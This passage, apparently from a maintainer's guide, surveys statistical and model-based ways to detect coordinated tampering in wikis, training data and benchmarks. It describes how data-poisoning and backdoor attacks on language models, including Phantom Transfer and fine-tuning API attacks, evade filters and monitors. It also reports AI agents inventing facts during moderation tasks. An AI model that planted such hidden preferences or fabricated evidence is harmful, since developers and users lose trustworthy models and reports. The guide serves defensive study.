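Both findings can be true because the test counts pairs of edits, and one agent working alone can produce many of them. An agent that builds a long page of links in ten edits on the same day creates 45 same-agent pairs. If one agent posts an answer and another thanks it, they create a single cross-agent pair. A few hundred solitary editing sessions can therefore produce more pairs than thousands of short exchanges.

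Cooperation could also have raised the share of cross-agent pairs only slightly in this test. If all 606 agents had been equally active, randomly shuffling their names would have made more than 99.8% of pairs cross-agent, so even perfect cooperation could have raised the share by less than 0.2 percentage points. Ordinary editing sessions could have lowered it much further. Murtuza acknowledges that the test has limited power to detect moderate coordination. The result is evidence that agents worked in sessions, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they also worked together.

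A maintainer can get a more useful test by counting each unbroken run of edits by one account as a single edit. Alternatively, the maintainer can shift each account's whole history by a random number of days, which preserves the account's working habits but breaks any connection with other accounts' timing. Either way, the maintainer should decide beforehand what coordination would look like, and report both the direction in which the result differs from the null model and whether the difference is significant.

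### Busy pages and other traps

Murtuza excluded the eight general pages because nearly every visitor edits them, with or without a plan. Adding them back increased the pairs from 27,162 to 556,513 and the cross-agent share from 89% to 95%. Those eight pages, out of 2,655, supplied 95% of all pairs. The number of pairs on a page grows with the square of the number of edits, so a few busy pages can determine the result for a whole dataset.

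But removing busy pages from the entire investigation would also be a mistake. One of the eight was apparently the front page, which the agents repeatedly vandalised and the moderator restored at least nine times. Murtuza at first excluded it from every analysis, then changed the program to exclude it only from the pair test.

Several other errors produced false zeros or low counts. The program at first matched none of the 5,217 deletions to a page's edit history, because page names had a prefix in one file but not in another. After Murtuza corrected this, 3,969 matched. An early search for communication used general words such as "message" and "reply" and found only 33 edits. Reading a sample of the agents' posts showed which words they used, which led to the figure of 4,320. A maintainer who gets zero should look at some raw records before concluding that nothing happened.

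Murtuza compared edits to each page in the week before a deletion with edits in the week after and found an average drop of 0.6 edits, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷. Some drop would be likely even if deletions had no effect on the agents, because the moderator could only delete a page that somebody had already written, and the week before would often contain edits for that reason alone.

The paper is a preprint by one author about one incident. It uses a simple permutation test, and Murtuza notes that a more elaborate version that shuffles whole relationships between accounts would better handle overlapping pairs. The test also relies on the names in the log, so an agent that posted under two names would count as two agents. The numbers may not apply to other wikis, but the account of the errors is more widely useful, because the logs and the program are public and anyone with an edit history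 could make the same mistakes.

### Testing everyone at once

A maintainer can test whether any group in the whole population of contributors is unusually coordinated, instead of testing millions of pairs. Evidence on how well this works comes from a different setting, where companies that sell access to AI models want to detect people who copy a model by training another one on its answers. These people can spread their questions over many accounts so that each account looks ordinary.

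*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) simulated these campaigns in a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Each test replaced 50 of the accounts active in a given week with colluding accounts that sent a typical number of questions, mostly on one subject. The detection program summarized the topics of each account's questions numerically and searched for the group of accounts whose topics shifted in the same direction. It raised an alarm if that group stood out more than the most distinctive groups in past weeks.

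When the colluders asked questions from a mathematics dataset, the main test caught them in 93% of trials, while tests that examined accounts one by one caught them in at most 1%. The whole-population test caught colluders in only 1% of trials when their questions came from a dataset covering many subjects. Khilar then fixed the design and tried three versions on 17 later weeks. They caught the mathematics campaign 86–100% of the time, with false alarms about 2% of the time.

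Nearly all the accounts flagged in an alarm were colluders, but they made up only 12–31% of the campaign, or roughly 6 to 15 of the 50 colluders. A maintainer who removed only those accounts would leave most of the colluders in place. The list is more useful as a starting point for finding the rest. In a separate trial, Khilar supplied 30% of the colluders and searched for accounts that behaved like them, which recovered at least 96% of the full group. The trial assumed that the investigator knew how many colluders there were, which a real maintainer would not.

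Khilar compares whole weeks rather than shuffling accounts or questions to build the null model, because shuffling would erase the ordinary coordination that a test has to tolerate. For example, hundreds of students may ask about the same homework problem on the same evening. Comparing whole weeks keeps these students in the baseline, but shuffling makes such a group look impossible, so the test flags it. The method that Silva and colleagues use has this weakness, and they acknowledge that its null model ignores shared topics and communities.

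The drawback is that a dataset has few past weeks. Khilar had 960 test windows without a campaign, but they came from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week resemble each other. No false alarms in 24 weeks would show only that the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 12%, by the 3/n rule from the section on random checks.

An operator can also corrupt the baseline. When a campaign grew slowly during the weeks that set the alarm threshold, the main test's detection rate fell from 95% to 12%. A maintainer can protect against this by keeping an old baseline and comparing the current one with it.

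These results probably overstate how well the method would work on a large dataset. The 50 colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts tested, whereas 50 sockpuppets among 10,000 contributors would be 0.5%. When colluders made up 2.5% of accounts or less, Khilar found no test that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms rare. Edits also leave different traces from questions to a chatbot. A single independent researcher conducted the study.

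### Do these accounts belong to one person?

Once a test has identified a group of accounts, the maintainer may want to know whether one person runs them all. On Wikipedia, contributors present evidence of sockpuppetry to an administrator, who may also check technical logs before deciding.

In *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, Raszewski and De Kock (2025) tried to support these investigations with a model that recognises a writing style. They collected 23,610 past cases and used the 13,549 that had enough text, 12,194 for training and 1,355 for testing. Each case contained edits by confirmed sockpuppets and by other people who worked on the same articles over the same period. The model's only input for each edit was the article's title and the contributor's short comment describing the edit.

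The task resembles a real investigation. The model learns from the edits of the most active sockpuppet in a case, then must pick out edits by the operator's other accounts. Because one account provides little text, Raszewski and De Kock first use meta-learning to train a general model that adapts quickly. They copy the model, train the copy briefly on one past case, move the general model's parameters a fifth of the way towards the copy's, and repeat this with thousands of cases.

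| Method | Detection rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 34% |
| Training on the new case alone | 70% | 60% |
| Training on all past cases together, then the new case | 75% | 51% |
| Meta-learning | 71% | 69% |

Meta-learning mainly reduced false alarms, but almost a third of its flags were still wrong. About a third of the edits in the test cases came from sockpuppets, which made the task easier than searching a whole wiki. The scores imply a false-positive rate between 15% and 20%. If only 1% of edits came from sockpuppets, about 4% of the flags would be right. The model is therefore unsuitable for screening every contributor, though it might help in cases where there is already other evidence.

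The model also performs poorly when the comments contain little information. A quarter of all edits in the data had no comment. In one case, the sockpuppets usually wrote only the name of the section they had changed, as many honest editors do, and the model couldn't tell them apart. Adding the text of the edits might help. But an operator could use a language model to give each account a different style, which Raszewski and De Kock did not test.

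Even a correct match doesn't prove tampering. Wikipedia contributors may have good reasons for using more than one account, such as protecting themselves when they edit politically sensitive articles. Some people have gone to prison for editing Wikipedia. The model learned only from malicious cases and has no safeguard against exposing someone who uses a second account for safety, so a maintainer should keep its results private.

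### AI agents as investigators

Reading the edits of every flagged group takes a lot of time, and AI agents might be able to help. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on moderation tasks, including 35 on Wikipedia. Each Wikipedia task began with a report about a suspicious edit. The agent could open other pages to gather evidence, and then had to approve the edit, flag it, revert it or escalate the case.

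Seven of the tasks involved coordinated editing. In each, three accounts had changed the same article within a short time, all pushing it in the same direction. Account age didn't help identify the coordination, so an agent had to notice the similarity in the accounts' behaviour. The eight models averaged 10.2% on these tasks, even with partial credit for some cautious answers, while picking one of the four actions at random would be exactly right 25% of the time.

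The same models did much better when they could settle a case by checking one fact.

| Type of Wikipedia task | Average score for decisions |
|---|---|
| A claim that another article contradicts | 76.6% |
| An honest edit that an automatic filter flagged | 73.6% |
| A plausible claim whose source doesn't support it | 63.8% |
| An edit by someone with a conflict of interest | 45.6% |
| Coordinated editing by three accounts | 10.2% |

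The agents rarely looked beyond the page where they started. When Sakib and colleagues gave them hints about where to find the evidence, the agents opened slightly more of the relevant pages, but their average decision score on the Wikipedia tasks didn't improve, and five of the eight models did worse. In 12.6% of runs across all the tasks, including ones about online shopping and Reddit, the agents invented facts, such as numbers that weren't on any page they had visited.

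Seven tasks are too few to give a precise score for coordinated editing. The models tested, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer the newest, so better agents may already exist. Before relying on one, a maintainer can test it on old cases with known outcomes, including some in which the accounts turned out to be innocent. It is safer to have the agent collect the edits, times and sources in a table with a link to each record, and have a person check the records and decide.

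### People who coordinate honestly

All these methods detect people who didn't act independently, but many honest contributors don't act independently either. At an edit-a-thon, a group meets to improve articles on a chosen subject, so its members work on the same pages on the same afternoon, often from a shared reading list. A teacher may ask 30 students to add a paragraph each to related articles before a deadline. Their accounts will probably be new, and most will stop being used when the course ends, much like a batch of sockpuppets. After a major news event, strangers make similar changes within minutes because they have read the same report.

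One of the 11 groups that Elmas and colleagues found consisted of people who had posted an identical message urging restraint in the war. The text came from a campaign by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying organisation. The posts were coordinated, but the organisation had promoted the campaign openly on its website. The researchers also checked 191 of the posts that the groups had shared most widely and judged 12 to be misleading. The widely shared misleading claims were concentrated in three groups. Most of the others were engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals.

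Khilar got a similar result with simulated customers who used three or ten accounts to run a standard mathematics test on a model. These customers set off the alarm in about 80% of trials, as often as the people copying the model did. Changing the threshold would not have separated the two groups, because they were doing almost the same thing.

A reviewer needs information beyond the statistics to distinguish a class or organised event from a secret plan. An event page, a course listing or a note on the contributors' profiles may explain why the accounts behave alike. The reviewer can also compare the group with a known class or edit-a-thon of about the same size. If the flagged accounts are no more alike than the participants in that known group, the evidence for a secret plan is weak. The evidence is stronger if the accounts pretend not to know each other, support one another in votes,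 or continue to act alike long after any event has ended. The reviewer has to read the content to answer the separate question of whether the edits favour the same company or politician.

It also makes sense to ask contributors a neutral question, such as "Are you editing as part of a group?" A student can usually name the course, and an organiser may be glad to add a missing disclosure. An accusation of sockpuppetry does an honest person much more harm than a question, particularly if it leads to a block. Some Wikipedia contributors have spent years building a reputation under one account name, and Raszewski and De Kock warn that wrongly classifying them as sockpuppets would damage the community.

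If the evidence still points to a secret plan, someone who did not run the test should review it before anyone is blocked. The reviewer needs the original edits, the number of pairs or groups tested, and any innocent explanation the account holders have offered, because they can learn almost nothing from a similarity score of 0.65 alone.

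## Looking for a shared direction in the content

Accounts can behave alike for innocent reasons, so someone still has to check whether what they wrote leans the same way. This check can also expose a campaign that left no link between accounts, such as one in which every account made a single edit.

### Adding up small shifts

Suppose a maintainer scores each edit to a company's page by how much more favourable it makes the page. The scores of honest edits average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The scores of tampered edits have the same standard deviation but average 0.1. This difference is too small to identify a single tampered edit by its score. A check that flagged the most favourable 5% of honest edits would flag only about 6% of the tampered ones.

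An average is steadier than a single score. The average of n independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the average of n tampered edits lies this many standard deviations above the honest average:

z = 0.1 / (1/√n) = 0.1√n

With 400 edits, z is 2, and with 1,600 it is 4. An honest group of edits would differ from the expected value by at least 2 standard deviations in either direction about once in 20 times, and by at least 4 about once in 16,000.

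These odds apply to a subject that the maintainer chose beforehand. If the maintainer tests 10,000 subjects, about 450 untampered ones will exceed the threshold of 2 by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the maintainer needs a threshold of about 4.6. At that threshold, the maintainer has an even chance of detecting a campaign that makes about 2,100 edits on one subject, because (4.6 / 0.1)² is 2,116. The chance rises to 95% at about 3,900 edits.

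Larger shifts are much easier to find, since doubling the shift divides the required number of edits by four.

| Average shift per edit | Edits for an even chance, one chosen subject | Edits for an even chance, 10,000 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 2,100 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 85 |

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who added material on animal welfare, made 125 edits. If each edit had shifted a suitable score by 0.1, z would have been only 1.1, but with a shift of 0.5 it would have been 5.6. Many campaigns are probably too small for this test to detect unless each edit shifts the score by a fairly large amount.

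Honest edits on the same subject dilute the effect. If 400 of a page's 1,600 edits are tampered, the average shift falls to 0.025 and z is 1, compared with 2 for the 400 edits alone. A maintainer who suspects certain accounts can therefore run a stronger test by including only those accounts' edits.

### The score, the subject and the baseline

Before running the test, the maintainer has to decide what to measure. A score for tone would miss a campaign that changes dates or casualty figures. A score based on word counts would miss an edit that moves a criticism to the bottom of the page, because every word is still there. If the maintainer designs a score after noticing something odd in the edits, it will almost always give an impressive result on those same edits. To avoid this, the maintainer can develop the score on one half of the edits and test it on the other.

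Trying several scores only moderately increases the number of edits needed for detection. Twenty scores on each of 10,000 subjects make 200,000 tests, which raises the threshold from 4.6 to about 5.2 and the required number of edits from 2,100 to about 2,700. A campaign is harder to detect if none of the scores captures its direction.

Investigators also need to define which pages belong to the subject they are testing. A campaign for an airline might edit the pages on its chief executive, its rivals and a crash, so a test of only the airline's own page would miss those edits. A test of every page about aviation would cover the whole campaign, but also thousands of unrelated edits.

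Errors in the baseline are the most dangerous, because their effect on the z-score grows with the number of edits. Suppose a company settles a lawsuit and honest contributors update its pages, making the average edit 0.05 standard deviations more favourable than usual. Without any tampering, z is 2 after 1,600 edits and 5 after 10,000. Comparing the company with similar ones over the same months removes the effect of industry-wide trends, but not of news about the company itself, so a person has to check whether real events explain the shift.

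Honest edits are also not fully independent. If the scores of any two edits have a correlation of 0.01, the average of 1,600 edits has a standard deviation about four times as large as the simple formula assumes, so a z of 4 falls to about 1 after correction. The maintainer can measure this variation by calculating the same average for many past groups of honest edits.

### Why checking one item at a time has a limit

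Even a very good reviewer, human or machine, can miss tampering when checking items one at a time. In a dataset of news reports about an airline, for example, honest contributors might submit reports of both delays and punctual flights, while a tamperer could slant the dataset by submitting only genuine reports of delays. Each of the tamperer's reports is true and identical to something an honest contributor might have sent, so any check that flags it must also flag the same report from an honest contributor.

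Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this limit in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, showing that customers who can give a company's model further training could teach it forbidden material with samples that were each harmless and natural-looking. Their attacks worked through OpenAI's service and evaded a stronger monitor the team had built, although that monitor caught earlier attacks. The customer supplies the whole training set, which is more control than most contributors to a shared dataset have, but the finding carries over to any check that judges each item separately.

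The statistical distance between two sources of data ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they never produce the same output. It equals the largest gap any check can achieve between its detection rate and its false-positive rate. For the scores in the example above, the distance between one tampered edit and one honest edit is about 0.04, so a check that uses only this score can achieve a gap of at most about 4 percentage points. When the scores of 1,600 edits are averaged, the distance rises to about 0.95.

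Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much harm contributors can do while staying close to honest behaviour. In their model, m contributors supply the training data and an attacker controls k of them. Each contribution from those k must stay within a statistical distance p of what the contributor would honestly have sent. For example, each might send an honest item 80% of the time, which keeps p at 0.2 or below. Take any bad outcome, such as the finished model getting a particular question wrong, and let μ be its probability without an attack. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that some attack can raise this probability to about

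μ^(1 − pk/m)

If 10 of 100 contributors are tampering, p is 0.2, and the bad outcome has a 1% chance of happening anyway, then pk/m is 0.02 and the attack raises the chance from 1% to 0.01^0.98, or about 1.1%. If the attacker controls half the contributors and can send anything, p is 1 and the chance rises from 1% to 10%.

The proof covers every learning method, including those with built-in defences, and the attack needs no false labels. No training procedure can therefore entirely remove the influence of dishonest contributors. However, the formula gives only the increase that some attack can always achieve, which is tiny in the first case. An attack designed for a particular system may do far more damage. The proof also assumes that the attacker knows a lot, including the data sent so far, and can draw samples of what honest contributors would send.

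Despite this result, a test of all the contributions together may still detect such attacks. Many contributions that each differ only slightly from honest ones can differ greatly as a group, as the edits with a shift of 0.1 do.

### Comparing words and finding copies

In the simplest content test, the maintainer compares the rate at which each word appears in the suspect material and in a reference collection, and looks for differences larger than chance would explain. Suppose "alleged" normally appears 120 times per million words on pages about companies. A batch of edited pages with 2 million words should contain about 240 uses. If it contains only 160, the shortfall is about five standard deviations under the simplest model, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the expected count.

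An article that uses "alleged" once will often use it again, so the true standard deviation is larger than if each use were independent. Counting the pages that contain the word reduces this problem. Rare words need a minimum count, or a word that appears once in the batch and never in the reference will seem infinitely overused. The choice of reference also matters, because a batch of medical articles will look extremely suspicious compared with general web text.

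Word counts take little compute and are easy to explain, and a reviewer can go straight to the passages that produced them. They work well when tamperers insert an odd trigger or keep deleting the same term, but fail when the tamperers vary their wording.

Near-duplicate search finds passages that somebody has copied with small changes. A common method breaks each text into overlapping runs of words and divides the number of runs that two texts share by the number of different runs in both together. Take these two sentences:

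The airline cut its safety budget in May.

The airline cut its safety budget in June.

Each has six runs of three words. They share five, and there are seven different runs in total, so their similarity is 5/7, or 0.71.

A corpus of 10 million documents has about 50 trillion pairs, too many to compare directly. Programs therefore give each document a short signature. They apply a hash function to all of the document's runs, keep only the smallest result, and repeat this with perhaps 100 different functions. The chance that two documents have the same smallest result for a given function equals their similarity, so two documents that match on about 71 of the 100 results have a similarity of about 0.71. The program only has to compare documents that already agree on several results.

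Searching for matching text is useful when one operator posts versions of the same text in many places. Many matches will still be innocent, because news agencies, press offices and software licences supply identical text to thousands of websites. A tamperer can also have a language model rewrite each copy until the copies share few runs of words.

### Comparing meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces for a text. Similar texts get similar lists, so embeddings can match texts that share a meaning but few words. The maintainer computes an embedding for each item, groups items whose embeddings are close, and looks for a group with an unexpected common feature, such as praise for one company in articles on unrelated subjects.

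Most groups will reflect topics, because football articles resemble one another more than they resemble chemistry articles, whoever wrote them. Two better approaches are to compare items within one topic, or to subtract the embedding of a page's old version from that of its new version and group the differences.

Activation clustering, a well-known variant, uses the internal activations of a model trained on the suspect data to split the items in each category into two groups, then flags the smaller group. It always flags something, even in untampered data, so the maintainer needs to know how distinct the two groups are on a clean dataset.

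Spectral signatures look for a direction instead of a group. Let x_i be the embedding of item i, and x̄ the average embedding of all the items. The maintainer subtracts x̄ from every embedding and finds v, the direction of length 1 along which the results vary most. Each item then gets the score

s_i = ((x_i − x̄) · v)²

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products, which gives the item's distance from the average along v. The maintainer removes or inspects the items with the highest scores.

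Here is a small example with two numbers per embedding. Eight honest items lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), two at each point, and two tampered items lie at (3, 3). The average is (0.6, 0.6), and the items vary most along the diagonal, so v is about (0.71, 0.71). Both tampered items score about 11.5, while the honest items score at most about 2.4.

The method works here because the tampered items are far enough from the rest to create the main direction of variation. A subtle campaign doesn't move items that far. If it shifts 10% of the items by 0.1 standard deviations, the variance along the direction of the shift increases by only 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1², or less than a thousandth of the variance among honest items. The direction v will then reflect an ordinary difference, such as article length. The averaging test can detect a shift this small with enough edits, but only if the maintainer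 already knows the direction.

A newer method called SPECTRE first rescales the embeddings to even out their ordinary variation, which makes unusual directions easier to see. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested SPECTRE and activation clustering against four backdoor attacks on an image classifier, each with 1% of the training pictures poisoned. The figures are the share of test pictures with the trigger that the model misclassified as the attacker intended, so lower is better.

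| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% |

Activation clustering almost eliminated the Narcissus attack but had almost no effect on the others, so a maintainer who had tested it only on Narcissus would have trusted it far too much.

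### Review by a language model

A language model can read far more text than a team of volunteers and can detect tone, insinuation and missing context. It can first read a sample of perhaps 1,000 items and list any suspicious themes, then go through the whole dataset and flag items that match a theme.

The first pass can miss rare tampering, because a random sample of 1,000 items will usually contain none of it. The second pass again relies on judging items one at a time, and has all the limits of that method.

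The model is more useful when it sees related edits together. The maintainer can collect 50 changes to pages on one subject, remove the account names, and ask the model whether the changes lean in any direction. Batches from comparable subjects, presented in the same way, show how often the model reports a lean that isn't there. The model's answers are still only leads, because a reviewer asked to find a pattern will often find one. An item may also contain instructions aimed at the model, so the review program should treat all dataset text as material to assess, never as commands.

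### Starting from a few confirmed cases

Most of these methods search for anything unusual, but a maintainer who has already confirmed a few bad items can search for others like them. Han and colleagues designed SAGE for this situation. They tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories, after poisoning 500 of those images with changes too slight for a person to notice easily.

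SAGE needs a small verified set. The default one had 22 pictures: two clean pictures from each category and two confirmed bad ones. A separate model, which had trained on a different image collection, turns every picture into an embedding. The program then compares each remaining picture with all 22 and calculates a weighted average:

score = (total weight of the confirmed bad pictures) / (total weight of all 22)

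The weight of a verified picture is e^(τ × similarity), where similarity is the cosine measure from the previous section and τ controls how much more weight the closest pictures get. SAGE removes any picture that scores 0.5 or more. Suppose τ is 13 and a picture has a similarity of 0.7 to each of the 20 clean examples. If its similarity to both bad examples is 0.9, it scores 0.57 and SAGE removes it. If that similarity is 0.85, it scores 0.41 and stays.

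The team tested SAGE against three kinds of attack that aim to make a model misclassify one chosen picture, each at three strengths. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence and in 0% to 5% with SAGE. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 bad pictures on average and removed 769 to 995 pictures in total. Roughly a third to a half of the removed pictures were clean, and these made up 1% or less of all clean pictures. EPIC, which uses no verified examples, removed about 9,000 to 20,000 pictures.

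SAGE did less well on harder tests. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories, it found 126 of 250 poisoned images, though this still lowered the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. It cut the Narcissus backdoor's success rate from 91% to 13%, but the Wicked-Blended attack still worked 46% of the time.

The clean examples mattered as much as the bad ones. SAGE wrongly removed about 200 honest pictures when the team took equal numbers of clean examples from each category, but 1,500 to 2,200 when it chose them at random. A maintainer who adapted the idea to text would need clean examples from every major topic, or honest articles on omitted topics might look suspicious because they resembled none of the examples.

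Finding the first confirmed cases can take a lot of reviewing. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned pictures of this kind. If 1% of pictures are bad and reviewers recognise 14% of those, they must look at about 1,400 pictures to find two. In shared datasets, volunteers have already undone many bad edits, which can supply the first cases with less work. However, a search based on those edits will be better at finding similar, noticeable tampering.

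The team tested SAGE only on images and not against an attacker who had planned for it. Such an attacker could make the bad items differ from one another, so that confirming two would reveal little about the rest. Han and colleagues name this as a threat to the method's central assumption. They also did not test the effect of a bad picture getting into the verified clean set. Other methods that rely on clean examples can fail badly with even slight contamination. One detector did worse than guessing after a single bad picture entered its set of 100.

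### A preference that survived filtering

The hardest published test of these methods on text is Phantom Transfer, an attack that Draganov and colleagues first posted in February 2026. It gives a model a hidden preference by training it on example answers that don't mention what it comes to prefer.

The team instructed a model to favour a target, then had it answer about 52,000 everyday requests, such as converting a temperature or explaining a technical term. They discarded every answer that mentioned the target or that a second model rated as even slightly favourable to it. The remaining answers looked short and ordinary. The team then trained other models on them, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and asked each model roughly 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country".

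The four targets were Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom. Models trained on a clean version of the data almost never named the target, but those trained on the altered data often did, even when another company's model had written the answers. One exception was GPT-4.1, which failed to produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset, perhaps because it wouldn't adopt the role.

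In a wider test with 30 public figures, the effect varied widely. For the largest model tested, which had 27 billion parameters, the share of answers naming the target rose by at least 10 percentage points for only 11 of the 30. It rose by 54 points for Neil Armstrong and not at all for George Orwell or Angela Merkel, so an attacker could not count on being able to promote any person they chose.

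Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences, one of which was a control that removed 10% of items at random. Two compared word frequencies and two used review by a language model, with one realistic and one unrealistically strong version of each. The strong word comparison used a clean copy of the same dataset as its reference, and the strong reviewer was told the target and exactly how the attack worked. Another defence had a second model paraphrase every answer. Four used embeddings, including activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE. The last was a classifier trained on real examples of the bad data.

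The team first checked that the word comparison and the model review could catch other attacks. The table gives both methods' detection rates. The team tested the realistic versions on the trigger-word dataset and the strong versions on the next two datasets. The Phantom Transfer row covers both versions and all four targets.

| Dataset | Word frequencies | Language-model review |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with an unusual trigger word | 100% | 100% |
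| Facts that lead a model to adopt Hitler's persona | 100% | 100% |
| A set about Israeli dishes with a hidden effect | 0% | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer | 4.1–5.4% | 0.1–5.8% |

The team also rebuilt the attacks of Davies and colleagues with harmless questions. A reviewing model given a full description of the attacks removed all 1,035 bad examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. Knowing the pattern can therefore overcome the limit of checking items one at a time when the pattern leaves a clear mark on each item.

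The same knowledge hardly helped with Phantom Transfer. Even the low detection rates in the table overstate how well the defences worked, because the realistic versions flagged similar or larger shares of clean data (3.6% for word frequencies and 7.8% for model review). The word comparison mostly picked out the formatting of computer code. The informed reviewer picked out traces of British usage in the pro-UK data, such as "bin liners" in a list of party supplies, but these were a small part of the dataset.

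The most important question is whether the trained model still has the preference. These are the shares of answers that named the target after three of the treatments.

| Model and target | Random removal | Informed reviewer | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, UK | 50% | 56% | 44% |
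| GPT-4.1 Mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, UK | 36% | 32% | 52% |

On average, paraphrasing lowered the figure from 57% to 39% for GPT-4.1 and from 60% to 33% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Draganov and colleagues call these reductions marginal, which understates them. Paraphrasing weakened most of the attacks but did not reliably stop them. Each figure is based on about 50 questions, so differences of around ten points may be chance.

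None of the four embedding methods stopped the attack on GPT-4.1 Mini, which still named the target in 30% to 82% of answers. The classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin but left the other three preferences at 34% to 56%.

Nobody knows exactly what carries the preference. Models may learn faint associations between ways of writing and particular people or places, and these may persist when another model rewords the text. In a related experiment, the team used a different technique to produce answers that openly favoured the target, but these usually transferred the preference less well. Scoring answers for visible favouritism may therefore be a poor way to find the ones that transfer the preference.

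### Detecting a bad dataset without finding the bad items

These defences failed to remove enough bad items, but a maintainer may still be able to tell that a dataset as a whole is bad. The classifier sorted items into five kinds, clean or favouring one of the four targets, and was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That accuracy is far too low to clean a dataset, but the weak evidence in each item adds up. Over 1,000 items, guessing would give about 200 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 13, so 300 correct answers would be almost eight standard deviations above chance.

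A real maintainer wouldn't have examples of the attack to train a classifier on. They could still compare a new source with a trusted one of the same kind, and leave out all of the new source if the two differ in a way that nobody can explain. This protects the model without identifying the bad items, but it also excludes any honest work in that source.

Draganov and colleagues also recommend auditing the model after training. When they asked the models direct questions about their preferences, a judge model flagged something odd in every evaluation of the plain pro-Reagan attack, but also in 30% of evaluations of an unpoisoned model. Petri, an automated auditing tool that holds long conversations with a model, barely distinguished the poisoned model from the unpoisoned one. The team then made a backdoored version, in which a mention of Reagan triggered a preference for Catholicism. Direct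 questions were much less effective against it, presumably because they rarely included the trigger.

The attack is less of a threat to a typical shared dataset than these results suggest. In most of the experiments, every training item came from the attacker, and in the backdoor experiment, half did. A few sockpuppets among thousands of contributors would supply a much smaller share, which would weaken the effect. All the datasets contained short answers for further training, so the results may not apply to the web text that models learn from first. The researchers thought the items looked harmless but did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot what the automated checks missed.

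## Checking a benchmark's answers and tests

A benchmark is far smaller than a training corpus, so the maintainer has fewer items to check, but a tamperer also needs fewer changes. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and model A gets 400 right while model B gets 397. A tamperer finds two questions that A got right and B got wrong, and changes the answer key on each from A's answer to B's. B now leads by 399 to 398.

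Each change of this kind moves the gap by two questions, so three changes would overturn a lead of 1 percentage point. A random check is likely to miss so few edits. By the sampling formula given earlier, a reviewer who checks 50 of the 500 questions has about a 19% chance of drawing at least one of the two changed questions and a 1% chance of drawing both.

The maintainer could check all 500 questions, but if they are hard enough to take an expert half an hour each, that would take 250 hours. Dozens of models may already have answered the questions, and the maintainer can use the pattern of their answers to choose which questions to read first.

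### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory to analyse exams taken by people. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. The chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Discrimination controls how steeply that chance rises with ability, so a question with high discrimination separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

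| Question | Weak model (θ = −1) | Average model (θ = 0) | Strong model (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty, high discrimination (b = 0, a = 2) | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Average difficulty, low discrimination (b = 0, a = 0.5) | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| Hard, high discrimination (b = 1, a = 2) | 2% | 12% | 50% |

In practice, all of these values are unknown. A program takes a table of which models matched the answer key on which questions and searches for the values that make those results most probable.

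A fuller version of the formula adds a floor, c, and a ceiling, d:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The floor is the chance that a very weak model's answer matches the key, which would be 25% if it guessed among four options. The ceiling is the same chance for a very strong model, which should be close to 100% on a sound question.

If the answer key is wrong, weak models sometimes match it by guessing, but strong models choose the correct answer and are marked wrong. The chance of matching the key therefore falls as model ability rises.

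### Finding wrong keys without labels

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) searched for this reversed pattern in seven benchmarks. In four of them (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench), a model picks the best of two or more responses to a request. The other three are GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and multiple-choice versions of the mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K. Land and Bikel collected 114 models' answers to about 21,000 questions, leaving out any model whose results closely matched another's.

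They first estimated each model's ability from questions on which better models did better, so that wrong answer keys would not distort the scale. They then fitted two curves to each question, a rising one with its ceiling fixed at 1 and a falling one with its ceiling fixed at 0, and subtracted the rising curve's average log-likelihood from the falling curve's. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a curve gives to the observed results, so a positive difference means that the falling curve fits better.

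Suppose four of ten weak models match the answer key on a question, but only one of ten strong models does. The best a rising curve can do is give every model a 25% chance of matching, for an average log-likelihood of −0.56. A falling curve can give the weak models a 40% chance and the strong ones 10%, for an average of −0.50. The difference is +0.06, so the question goes on the list for review.

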